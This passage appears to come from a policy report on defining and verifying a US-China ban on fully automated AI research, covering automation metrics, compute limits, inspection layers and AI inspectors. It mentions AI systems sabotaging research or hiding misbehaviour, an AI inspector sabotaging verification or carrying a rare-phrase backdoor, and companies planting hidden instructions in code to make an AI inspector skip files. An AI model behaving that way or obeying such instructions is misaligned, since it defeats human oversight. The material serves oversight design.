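Meanwhile, the American government has continued to treat AI as a race. Bessent told CNBC that the United States was ahead and "must stay ahead", and that the understanding on military AI would not affect the competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centers. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the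 rule. The officials responsible for cooperation with China were also helping to restrict its computing power. The limits might increase American leverage in negotiations, but China might respond by refusing to reveal what chips it has.

China has recognised the danger of AI improving itself, but so far only in non-binding guidance. In an interview for The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the technology analyst Poe Zhao says that version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework names recursive self-improvement as a risk and asks developers to check safety during training. The framework gives outside evaluators no legal right to monitor that training continuously. China's binding rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public, and regulators can inspect those companies' training data and algorithms. A laboratory that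 kept its models to itself might fall outside these rules, even though recursive self-improvement could take place there.

The incident channel resembles an early step in the staged plan that Scher and colleagues describe. The same stage includes confidential reports and warnings of large training runs, but the United States and China have announced neither.

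## What a ban on fully automated research would have to define

Xi's call to keep AI under human control is too broad to serve as a rule. A ban would need wording that an inspector could apply to one company in one week, at a site where AI agents write most of the code and people still hold jobs as researchers.

A ban would fail if it defined automated research too broadly or too narrowly. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "AI R&D automation" to mean any use of AI that speeds up AI research and development (R&D). A ban using that definition would outlaw what every leading AI company does each day. A ban only on research with no human involvement would outlaw almost nothing, because a company could comply by keeping one employee in a nominal role.

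A rule between these extremes could specify which decisions people must make, how much of the work AI may do, how capable the models may be, how fast AI may improve, or how much computing power agents may use for research. An inspector would need different evidence for each.

### What companies already measure

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research its model Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). That paper breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks, as the O\*NET database does for American jobs, and rates the automation of each task from 0 to 5.

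| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful |
| 1 | Helps occasionally, for example with looking things up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions |
| 4 | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
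| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude worked at level 4 ("leads") in 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5. The share of Anthropic's research that counts as automated was therefore over 90 percent if the threshold is level 3, 26 percent if it is level 4, and zero if it is level 5.

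Anthropic produced these figures itself, from Slack messages and other internal records. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. A treaty would make these problems worse, because a high score, which may impress investors today, could bring penalties under a ban. A company would then have a reason to rate doubtful tasks at level 3.

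OpenAI instead compares the working time of agents and people. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so agents supplied about 76 percent of the combined working time. However, an agent's hour and a person's hour may produce very different amounts of research.

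The same document shows that people were still needed. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. An inspector could not conclude that OpenAI, at 76 percent, was three times as automated as Anthropic, at 26 percent, because one company counted hours and the other rated tasks.

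### Decisions reserved for people

OpenAI says its staff still choose what to research, which findings to follow up, and when to expand, halt or release a system. A treaty could require people to keep making these decisions. To show a breach, an inspector would look for a large training run that no person had decided to start, or for permissions that let agents start one by themselves.

A ban would have to define human oversight as more than a record of approval. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research and exercising informed control over it. The paper also describes an experiment in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage research and counts how often its safeguards detect the sabotage. Inspectors could adapt this by mixing faulty proposals with real ones. A reviewer who approved all the faulty ones would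 not be controlling the research, even if every approval was logged.

A rule requiring human approval could not cover everything agents do. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and approving them at one second each would have taken about 1,650 people working full time. A treaty would have to specify a few important decisions that need approval, and agents might still prepare those so thoroughly that only one option looked sensible.

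Companies may also have handed over many of these decisions to AI systems before any treaty takes effect. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research by then, perhaps all of it. Companies would have to put people back in charge of work that those people no longer followed closely. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who stop doing such work can lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors.

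### The share of work AI does

A percentage limit on AI's share of research would have to specify how that share is measured. OpenAI points out that as automation advances, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time. If AI did 95 of a company's 100 research tasks, the company would be 95 percent automated by number of tasks, but its staff could still work as many hours as before on the other five.

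A company could also lower its score by giving people unnecessary work. The list of tasks may go out of date. AI systems might not need to do some of the tasks that humans do, such as writing memos, and Epoch AI warns that they might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research. A list based on today's jobs would then miss the activity that the treaty was meant to stop.

### Capable models and fast progress

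Some AI companies already define the danger by what a model can do. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's concern about the misuse of "models capable of accelerating the rate of AI progress". A treaty could ban companies from using a model that scored above some limit on tests of AI research ability. Inspectors could run the tests themselves, possibly before anyone had started a recursion.

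Whether AI systems outperform human researchers could depend on the test. Tom's Hardware describes comparisons on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. The best agents beat human experts when both had two hours, but the experts were ahead at eight hours and scored about twice as high at 32. IFP reports a different outcome on an open problem in AI safety. With five to seven days for each side, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 percent and two human researchers improved it by 23 percent. The models and tasks differed, so the results do not contradict each other. But a government that wanted a lenient rule could ask for the kind of test most likely to produce one.

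Tests also become too easy as AI systems improve. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, in 2024 AI systems reproduced about 20 percent of the results in CORE-Bench, a test based on published research. Fifteen months later they had reached the top of its scale. Any treaty that named a particular test would need a way to replace it, and the two governments would have to agree on the replacement.

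The bigger drawback is that a capability limit would apply to a company that used the model only to serve customers and left all its research to people. Scher and his MIRI colleagues would accept this, but companies would lose valuable products that a narrow ban is meant to let them keep.

A limit on pace would address the fear of a sudden lead more directly. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring how much less computation developers need each year to reach a given level of performance. A treaty might prohibit a reduction of more than tenfold in a year. The usual reduction is estimated at about threefold in MIRI's draft treaty. If a company's human researchers added an invention as important as the transformer, which cut the necessary computation about sevenfold, the year's total reduction would be about 21-fold, and the company would break the rule without automating any research. But recursive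 self-improvement that produced only the usual threefold gain, which IFP considers possible, would be legal.

Even with good access, evaluators may not agree on what caused a speed-up or how large it is. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR and Anthropic were cooperating, whereas American and Chinese inspectors would be rivals interpreting the same kind of evidence.

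A ban could also limit how much a model speeds up researchers' labour. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* uses "3x AIs" for systems that would speed it up threefold. To apply such a limit, an inspector would have to estimate how fast the same staff would have worked without the model, which no record can show directly.

### Computing power for agents

An inspector could count computation without judging anyone's motives or attention, and would find a breach if records showed that agents doing AI research had used more than their limit. Companies already keep some figures of this kind. Mint reports that, in a sample week in July, Anthropic gave safety work about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research, and about 12 percent of the portion used for AI-driven research. To calculate the second percentage, Anthropic had to separate AI-driven research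 from the rest. OpenAI can also put a price on its agents' work, and its median researcher was using more than $600 of agent computing a day by mid-August.

The limit would have to cover the computation used by the experiments that agents start, as well as by the agents themselves. Agents running on 1,000 chips could design experiments that run on 50,000 others. If inspectors counted only the first 1,000, they would miss 98 percent of the chips in use.

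A ban would also have to cover every model. In August OpenAI restricted research with its Astra models for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to those models for one kind of training fell by 59 percent in a week. Other models took up about 85 percent of the freed chips. OpenAI concludes that companies will naturally find other uses for restricted computing power. A treaty that limited only the most capable agents might therefore lead a company to give more research to slightly weaker ones.

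Any fixed limit would also become looser as methods improved, because agents could do more research with the same computation. Many discoveries already need little computation. Scher cites a study which found that developers had used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to work out about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A limit on agents' computation would make it harder for them to test ideas on a large scale but would not stop them from coming up with new ones.

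### Three difficult cases

The five rules differ on whether a ban would cover three arrangements. A company might have one employee approve thousands of agent proposals an hour, or it might let people set goals and leave everything else to agents. A state might divide the research among several firms so that none of them was fully automated.

| What the rule limits | One employee approves thousands of proposals an hour | People set goals and agents do the rest | A state divides the work among firms |
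|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions made by AI | Breach only if approval must be informed | Breach only if people must do more than set goals | No breach at any one firm |
| AI's share of the work | Breach | Breach | No breach at any one firm |
| Capability of the models | Breach if a model scores above the limit | Breach if a model scores above the limit | Breach unless every firm uses models below the limit |
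| Pace of improvement | Breach only if AI improves too fast | Breach only if AI improves too fast | Breach only if AI improves too fast |
| Computing power for agents | Breach if agents use too much | Breach if agents use too much | Breach only if inspectors add the firms together |

An employee who reviews 3,600 proposals an hour has one second for each and cannot be exercising informed control. It is harder to decide how a treaty should treat a reviewer who relies on software. At Anthropic, a monitoring system checks every action that research agents take on the company's most-used platform. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious. Employees also supervise the agents they use, so those 50 cases are only part of Anthropic's human oversight. But the volume of work makes some automated review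 unavoidable. A treaty could allow automated review if the reviewer and the software together caught the faulty proposals that inspectors planted.

The companies' own terms don't settle whether research is fully automated when people only set the goals. An executive could write "make the next model better at mathematics" in a minute, and agents could then work for six months. Epoch AI's level 5 would include this because it allows a little human involvement. But in Anthropic's version, as Mint describes it, an AI system at level 5 also identifies the problem to work on, which the executive did here. OpenAI hopes to have an "automated AI researcher" that works under human supervision by March 2028. This could be the same arrangement if supervision meant only reading the final results.

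Epoch AI sorts AI research into six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. A state could divide the automation of these phases among three firms. One firm could automate deciding and designing, another building and running, and the third analysing and communicating. People at each firm would do the other four phases, perhaps only for show. Each firm would be a third automated, but if the firms passed their results to one another, AI systems would be doing all six phases of a single project. Only a rule that treated the firms as one project would reliably count this as a breach.

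None of the five rules is good enough by itself. Reserving decisions for people comes closest to what "fully automated" means, but it relies on judgments about how carefully someone has thought. A limit on computation would give inspectors a number to check but would not address who was in charge. The two rules together would be harder to evade, because a company that kept a token human reviewer would still face the limit on computation.

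### Records an agreement could require

Chan and colleagues propose 14 indicators of research automation and its effects, and recommend using them together because each is unreliable alone. They had company policies and national reporting rules in mind, but several of the indicators would suit a treaty.

A permission list would show what agents may do without approval. Surveys could establish how much AI influenced each important decision, such as whether to begin a training run. Time-tracking software would show whether researchers still spent time checking agents' work, though it would intrude on their privacy. Companies could also report how they divided computing power among research activities, and the share of their research budget that went to computing rather than staff. A rise in that share might mean that agents were replacing people, or only that chips had become more expensive.

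Counting the defects in AI-generated work would help in interpreting the other measures. If agents were making more of the important decisions and more defects were getting past reviewers, people would probably be losing control of the research. Chan and colleagues would also count incidents in which AI systems tried to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour.

For the more sensitive indicators, they suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect each company's secrets, but one company could break the rules without changing them much, so inspectors enforcing a ban would need figures for each company.

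METR's experience suggests how much companies would object to disclosure. Anthropic let METR see extensive private data but redacted parts of the published assessment, saying the details could help other AI developers. A treaty could similarly let inspectors see everything but report only their conclusions. But a Chinese inspector at Anthropic might be working for the kind of competitor the company was worried about.

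### A specimen commitment

The following text is an illustration. No government has proposed it, and the numbers are placeholders.

1. People at each declared organisation shall set its research goals, approve every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and choose which results go into its next model. They shall examine the evidence before each decision.
2. AI agents doing AI research, together with the experiments they start, shall use no more than a fifth of the computation that each party devotes to AI research.
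3. Organisations that exchange unpublished code, models or results shall count as one organisation.
4. Each organisation shall record these decisions, its agents' permissions and its use of chips. It shall keep the records for two years and show them to the other party's inspectors.

The threshold for approval is high enough for people to review every run that needs it. A data center with 100,000 H100s could complete only eight or nine runs of 10²⁴ FLOP a day, so a small team could study each one. Agents could start smaller experiments without approval, within the limit on their computation. An employee who approved thousands of proposals an hour would not meet the requirement to examine the evidence, and a company whose people only set goals would be in breach.

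The rule about exchanges between organisations would be the hardest to verify. Inspectors who doubt that a person really made a decision can question that person and test them with faulty proposals. To show that two firms secretly shared a discovery, inspectors would have to trace a small file, a conversation or an employee who changed jobs, possibly outside any declared site. Similar results at two firms would be weak evidence, since researchers often have the same idea independently. Scher suggests having at least five employees from different divisions periodically sign statements that their organisation is doing no forbidden research. The statements could also cover secret exchanges, but the few people who knew of one might not be among those who signed.

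China might contest this rule because companies, universities and military laboratories whose research the state coordinated could all count as one organisation. The United States would have a similar problem with its government programmes. Companies would dislike the rule too, since a partner's violation could put them in breach. The exception for published work would let organisations share results legally, but rivals could also read them, which would remove much of the advantage.

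The two governments would probably also disagree about the limit on computation. If American organisations devoted a million chips to AI research and Chinese ones 300,000, a limit of one fifth would give American agents 200,000 chips and Chinese agents 60,000. China would probably ask for the same absolute limit on both sides, which American officials might see as giving up their lead. Some companies would object to any limit. OpenAI wants much more capable automated researchers by 2028. In China, MiniMax marketed its M2.7 model as "self-evolving" and claimed that the model had handled a large share of its own reinforcement-learning research, although Tom's Hardware notes that nobody outside the company had replicated its tests.

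The requirement for human decisions might meet less resistance at first. OpenAI and Anthropic say they still leave such decisions to people, so signing now would change little about how they work. The requirement would slow their research once agents could make the decisions as well as people and much faster.

Opposition to opening the records would start in Washington. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Trump rejected new rules in September and called fears about AI "a hoax". Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies could pace themselves, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg preferred independent evaluators. But Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Altman's chief scientist at OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI itself says the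 law should make AI developers report publicly on their progress toward self-improving AI. Such a report could leave out the decision logs and chip records that a Chinese inspector would request.

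## Verifying work in declared data centers

A company's decision logs and chip records would help inspectors only if the inspectors could tell whether the records were accurate. The company and its government might both want to hide a violation, so inspectors would have to compare the records with things that are harder to fake, such as the number of chips in a building and the electricity those chips use.

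*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), breaks the task into four claims that inspectors have to confirm: the declared work happened as described, it obeyed the rules, the declared chips did no other large-scale work, and the country has no large stock of undeclared chips. A government that wanted to cheat would look for the claim that was hardest to check, so strong evidence for three of them cannot make up for weak evidence for the fourth. Undeclared chips are a separate problem, since the other three claims concern declared data centers, which inspectors can enter.

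### Declaring chips and counting them

Each government would first hand over a register of its AI data centers, listing every advanced chip with its owner and location. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that regulators could set up such a register in less than a year. New chips would be fairly easy to add because they come from few factories. Governments would have to trace the millions of chips already in use through company reports, with help from the few companies that made the chips.

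Inspectors could check a random sample of the chips instead of every one. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips and has secretly moved 1,000 of them to another site. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips, chosen at random by serial number, they have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that is missing. Between visits, cameras in sealed cases could watch for chips leaving the building. Scher and Thiergart point out that rival governments have accepted this much monitoring under nuclear treaties.

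Checking chips against the register would reveal missing chips but not extra ones in a hidden room. Baker and colleagues suggest copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks the design of nuclear plants, partly by visiting them during construction. The register would contain few commercial secrets, but attackers could use its list of sites to choose targets.

### Recording the work and repeating some of it

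For every large job, the company would record the code, model and data used, and which chips ran it. Baker and colleagues were considering rules about models, data and code. A ban on fully automated research would also require the record to name the person or agent that started the job.

These records would contain some of the company's most valuable secrets, so the company could keep them in its own building and give inspectors only a hash of each one, a short code that stops matching if anybody edits the record. Inspectors would later choose some hashes at random and ask for the corresponding records. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the inputs and outputs of a large model would add only about 0.01 percent to the cost of running it.

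Baker and colleagues propose a small "trusted cluster" of computers that would let inspectors test the records without taking them away. The inspectors would supply and operate the machines, while the company would control the room around them and check everything that left it.

Inspectors could use this cluster to repeat a sample of the declared work. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so inspectors could repeat the training between two consecutive copies and check whether it produces the later one. For inference, the ordinary running of a finished model, they would rerun the same input and compare the outputs. Rounding errors and random choices can make the results differ even when the developer has been honest, but Baker and colleagues think engineers can remove both causes with fairly simple methods.

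A company could still try to fool the test. It might splice together records of two training runs, so that only the join was false and a random sample would probably miss it. It might also submit a program that only pretends to train, copying in numbers its engineers prepared beforehand. Researchers have defences against some of these tricks. For example, a model has usually memorized the data it just trained on, so inspectors can check each saved copy for the data it should have memorized. But researchers have tried these defences in only a few experiments, and a state could spend years looking for new tricks.

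### Six sources of evidence

Repeating a sample of jobs can show that the declared work was real, but not that the chips did nothing else. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that inspectors could combine. They think a full version of any layer could check all four claims, so that a cheat who got past one layer would still have to get past the others.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
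|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The code, model and data that each chip used | Skilled attackers could probably defeat the features in existing chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips that does not fit the declared jobs | Tapping all the traffic would require new hardware around the chips |
| Sensors for power use and heat, with repeated samples of work | Chips working longer or harder than the declared jobs require | Large margins of error |
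| Whistleblower programmes | False records and secret work that employees know about | A small, loyal team might keep quiet |
| Interviews with staff | Accounts that contradict the records or one another | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Violations at any site, with or without the host's consent | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Features inside the chips would give inspectors the clearest view, but inspectors would have to trust hardware that a rival may have designed or altered. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in security features of this kind made by Intel and AMD. Engineers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. If inspectors stopped trusting four million H100s, replacing the chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

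Taps and sensors avoid some of this trouble because engineers can add them to existing chips and design them purely for security. The company would want to take some apart to check that they were not spying devices. Precise measurements might require one device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Inspectors could instead use one per rack of servers, but the measurements would be less exact.

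Whistleblowing and interviews need little new technology, and they work best when many people know about a project. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. A company that lied about a project of that size would have to keep hundreds of people quiet. But fully automated research might need only a handful of people who understood what the agents were doing, so the violation itself would remove most potential witnesses, though technicians and managers would remain. Baker and colleagues also suggest training AI systems that work as engineers to report violations. Anyone who wanted to cheat would then need people to help remove that training, and one of them might talk.

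The six layers therefore overlap less for this ban than for a limit on training. Inspectors could learn what a data center computed from chips, taps or sensors, but they would depend on employees and written records to learn whether a person understood an experiment before approving it.

### Adding up the computation

Inspectors would use the sensors for compute accounting, which resembles balancing a company's books. They would measure how long the chips were active and compare this with the time the declared jobs should have taken:

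chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (maximum operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's maximum speed that a job achieves. It ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work and the software. Inspectors would assume that the company ran its jobs efficiently, because otherwise the company could use some of the chips for secret work and blame slow software for the missing hours.

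This assumption can also make an honest company look guilty. If inspectors assume 40 percent utilization but the company achieved 38 percent, the declared jobs will account for only 95 percent of its chip-hours. At a site with 100,000 chips, 5,000 chips would seem to have run undeclared work. If inspectors assumed 38 percent and the company achieved 40, it could hide 5 percent of its work. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors help companies reach the expected efficiency. Companies might pay for this help, since it would lower their power bills.

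Inspectors could instead estimate how many operations chips perform from the power they draw. But power also depends on the type of calculation, the temperature and the age of the chip. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model, the chips' speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. A more detailed method would compare how power use rises and falls during a job with the usual pattern for that kind of job. Baker and colleagues want researchers to find out whether someone could compress a job into less time while producing the same pattern.

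A company could also fill gaps in its records with work it never did, for example by claiming to have run the same job twice. Inspectors would look for duplicates and for jobs that make no commercial sense. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI company that says it spent $1 billion on weather simulations.

### An illustrative month

For illustration, a declared data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents, each able to perform 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, would perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days at 40 percent utilization. If the declared jobs accounted for 99 percent of this, the other 1 percent would be about 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as 1,000 of the chips would perform in that time. MIRI's draft treaty would let no one use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model.

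Suppose the company used those 1,000 chips to run research agents. Agents generally use chips less efficiently than training does, so assume 10 percent utilization, which gives 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. A large model might need 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process each token (a word or piece of a word), so the chips could produce 500,000 tokens a second. That is enough for about 10,000 agents working at 50 tokens a second each, twice the number of technical staff that MIRI's researchers estimate for the leading AI companies, and the agents could work day and night.

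An inspector who tolerated a 1 percent gap in operations would allow four times as many hidden agents as one who tolerated a 1 percent gap in chip-hours, because agents use chips inefficiently. When running agents, 10²⁴ FLOP would keep about 4,000 chips busy for the month and support nearly 40,000 agents.

If the measurements are sound, the company could have used the unexplained chips to run at most about 10,000 agents of this type or to train one model with 10²⁴ FLOP, but not both. Experiments would use some of the same chips, so an even split would allow 5,000 agents, with 500 chips to test their ideas.

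Better methods would raise the ceiling. If a model needed a tenth of the computation per token, the company could run 100,000 agents on the same chips. Monthly gaps would also add up to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP over a year. In practice, inspectors would face errors larger than a 1 percent gap, as the difference between 38 and 40 percent utilization shows.

The calculation also leaves out the 99 percent of the work that the company has explained. Suppose its records assign 40,000 chips to customer service, but it secretly uses 4,000 of them for research agents. The records would still add up, and those 4,000 chips could run about 40,000 agents.

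### Research agents look like ordinary inference

Inspectors could verify a limit on training more easily, because a large training run needs thousands of chips that exchange data constantly. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data center into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from users but not the much larger flow of data that training across groups requires. Inspectors would need to watch the hardware but would not have to see any code.

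These slow connections would hardly hinder research agents, which mostly read and write text. With the figures from the example, one group of 128 chips could run about 1,300 agents. Their combined output would be roughly a quarter of a megabyte a second, less than an ordinary home internet connection can carry. The limit would prevent large experiments, but 128 chips are plenty for the kind of small experiments that led to many past discoveries.

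Power meters would not show which agents are doing AI research either. One agent might improve a training method while another repairs a customer's website, using the same model on the same type of chip. Inspectors could correctly classify both as inference and still not know that one was doing AI research. Baker and colleagues consider the distinction between training and inference too coarse for most rules. The categories also overlap, because developers increasingly use the output of one model to train the next.

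Inspectors would have to distinguish customer service from research by agents, and experiments started by agents from those started by people. Knowing the subject of the work would not be enough, because the ban would still let people use AI in their research. Under the specimen commitment, research agents and the experiments they started could together use at most a fifth of the computation for AI research. A company near that limit could gain a lot by labeling some of its research agents as customer service.

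Using separate machines for research and customers would make this kind of cheating harder. On the customers' machines, inspectors could treat AI research from the company's own accounts as suspicious. The company might respond by inventing customers, but inspectors could contact a sample of the customers and examine the company's financial records. At $2 per chip-hour, a price that Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, the company would have to fake nearly $6 million a month in payments for 4,000 chips.

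### Reading the code and the agents' work

Since measurements cannot identify automated research by themselves, somebody or something would have to read what the agents wrote. Scher describes several ways to do this in a catalog of 28 measures for verifying limits on AI research. He groups them by target:

| Target | Number of measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, search warrants, sting operations |
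| Declared organisations | 12 | Code review, resident auditors, recordkeeping |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Monitoring of inference, lists of approved models |
| Spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Protecting models that could automate research from theft |

Scher designed the catalog for a ban on research that makes AI more capable, whether people or machines do it. His list for declared chips therefore starts with a review of training code for new methods. Under a ban on fully automated research, a new method would be legal as long as people had directed the work, so inspectors would need to know how the company had developed it. That would make recordkeeping, which Scher ranks tenth of the twelve measures for declared organisations, much more important.

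Software companies usually record who wrote each change to their code and which account started each job. An inspector could take one important improvement and trace it back through its approval and experiments to the original request. If agents had assigned one another tasks for two weeks without a message from a person, that would be much better evidence of a breach than the topic of a single conversation. A company could forge the human messages, but it would have to match them to the timing of the jobs, and the inspector could question the employees who had supposedly written them.

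Scher also suggests that companies register research plans in advance. Under this ban, each plan could name the person responsible for a large training run. A run without a registered plan would then be a violation whatever its purpose, and the company could hardly claim to have misunderstood the rules.

Many AI companies already use automated classifiers to look for misuse in their models' inputs and outputs. Scher thinks it would be easy to add AI research to what the classifiers look for, but much harder to prove to an outsider that all inference on the relevant chips had passed through them. Users might also disguise research as something else. Reading everything would intrude on customers who had nothing to do with AI research, some of whom might be sending medical records or government secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest letting large customers keep their own logs and produce them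 on request, and exempting small ones if inspectors occasionally confirm that they are small.

Resident auditors could notice things that never appear in a log. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher proposes the same for some AI organisations. An auditor could attend the meetings where researchers choose their next experiments, and would probably notice if the meetings became a formality. But the auditor would also learn what the company planned to do next. In nuclear arms control, hosts limit what inspectors learn by accompanying them everywhere. Escorts in an AI company would make it harder for employees to speak freely. Baker and colleagues mention another option, a national inspection office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

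### AI systems as inspectors

The 10,000 agents in the example would produce 1.3 trillion tokens a month, far more than human auditors could read, but an AI inspector might be able to. It would examine code and agents' conversations inside a trusted cluster and report only whether the company had complied. The operators would then erase its memory, which they cannot do with a person. Ordinary test software would be more predictable, but its programmers would have to foresee every method of cheating, whereas an AI inspector could investigate anything odd it found.

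Reporting only a verdict would protect the company's secrets, but a government accused of a violation would demand reasons, which might expose those secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that the test could release a limited amount of further information, such as which records need more scrutiny. They warn that even a few kilobytes might give away an algorithm.

A single verdict would also hide how uncertain it was. Suppose an AI inspector reads 100,000 agent sessions, of which 20 belong to a hidden project. It finds 16 but also flags one in a thousand innocent sessions, or about 100. Only 16 of the 116 flagged sessions would be real violations. If one flag were enough for a finding of non-compliance, almost every company would fail every month, but if the inspector tolerated 150 flags, this project would go undetected. The two governments would have to agree on a threshold beforehand and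 let people examine some of the flagged sessions.

The company would also have time to study how to deceive the AI inspector. It could hide instructions in the code telling the inspector to ignore a particular file, or have its agents describe their research in innocent terms. Scher adds that the inspector might try to sabotage the verification. The AI inspector would be useless if the company gave it the wrong files, so inspectors would still have to match the files against the hashes and the measured activity of the chips.

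Each government would suspect an AI inspector that the other had built, since its developers could have trained it to overlook certain violations or report false ones. Both could test the same model before accepting it, but tests might not reveal behaviour that only a rare phrase would trigger. Each side could instead supply its own AI inspector, with people investigating whenever the two disagreed. This would protect against bias in one inspector, but not against mistakes that both made.

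### When the records do not match

A discrepancy would often have an innocent cause, such as a faulty meter or an inefficient program. Baker and colleagues recommend first asking for clarification. If 1,000 chips seemed to have done unexplained work, the company might answer that it had been testing them after repairs and provide the maintenance records.

If the answer was unconvincing, inspectors could recount all the chips in one part of the site, repeat more of the jobs run there, and question the people who worked there. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar when a nuclear plant's figures do not add up, even though a new inventory is slow and expensive. The wish to avoid such investigations would give companies a reason to keep accurate records.

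Beyond this, inspectors might ask for information that the agreement would normally protect. More of the company's employees could check the declarations first, since many would already know the secrets involved. As a last resort, inspectors could read the code themselves.

In an emergency, inspectors could demand that the company switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. Stopping 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day at $2 per chip-hour, not counting losses to customers who depended on them. This might be acceptable for a few days if the alternative was an attack on the data center, but a rival could also use repeated demands to damage a competitor. Governments might want independent approval for a shutdown, or compensation if inspectors found nothing wrong.

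Several small discrepancies might together conceal a large violation. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for ambiguous cases, so that a company could not exploit the margin of error every month without consequence. Inspectors would also have to work out whether the company had acted alone. If its government had promptly reported the problem, that would suggest the government was not involved.

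### What inspectors could use today

Governments could start some of these checks quickly, while others require technology that nobody has finished.

| Readiness | Tools |
|---|---|
| Usable now or within about a year | Chip registers, physical counts, cameras, interviews, whistleblower programmes, company logs |
| Partly developed | Security features in current chips, repetition of training samples, companies' own classifiers |
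| Not yet reliable enough for rival states | Taps on all traffic between chips, trusted clusters, compute accounting with sensors, AI inspectors |

Some of the partly developed tools already work between parties that trust each other. Nvidia and other chip designers offer Confidential Computing, which lets a chip run an agreed program on encrypted data without exposing the data to the people who wrote the program. In a trial, the UK AI Security Institute used it to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The data would be much harder to protect from a state that owned the chips and had years to attack them.

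Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors access can often replace technology that is not ready. In 2024 they thought chips able to report their own location securely were at least two years away, but inspectors can already count chips in person. Temporary access to a company's code would help inspectors learn which patterns of power use belong to which jobs. Without a trusted cluster, inspectors could read records on the company's own computers while its staff watched. Each of these substitutes would reveal more to a rival than the technology would, so an early agreement would probably involve more intrusive inspections than a later one, and governments might refuse it for that reason.

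Progress has been slow. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of a secure monitoring device for existing chips in less than two years. In August 2026 IFP reported that no technology for verifying the use of AI chips was mature, and that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide were working on the technical side of the problem. Funding has also been scarce. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for secure monitoring devices in 2024, while a single large rack of AI servers can cost over $3 million.

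IFP recommends that CAISI and the AI industry lead a consortium to develop the missing tools. The consortium would first set up testbeds, which are clusters of real AI hardware where researchers could try out monitoring devices and attempt to break them. An ideal testbed might cost tens of millions of dollars, and IFP hopes companies would cover part of that by lending equipment. The consortium would also help build a fully verifiable data center to find out whether the separate tools work together at a reasonable cost. American intelligence agencies would try to defeat its safeguards. IFP expects this to take a series of pilot projects. It does not name any organisation already assigned this work.

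IFP warns that without such tools, governments that wanted a reliable agreement would have to inspect data centers on a large scale or shut them down. A narrow ban on automated research would then lose much of its appeal, because governments could verify a complete stop more easily than who was directing the work.

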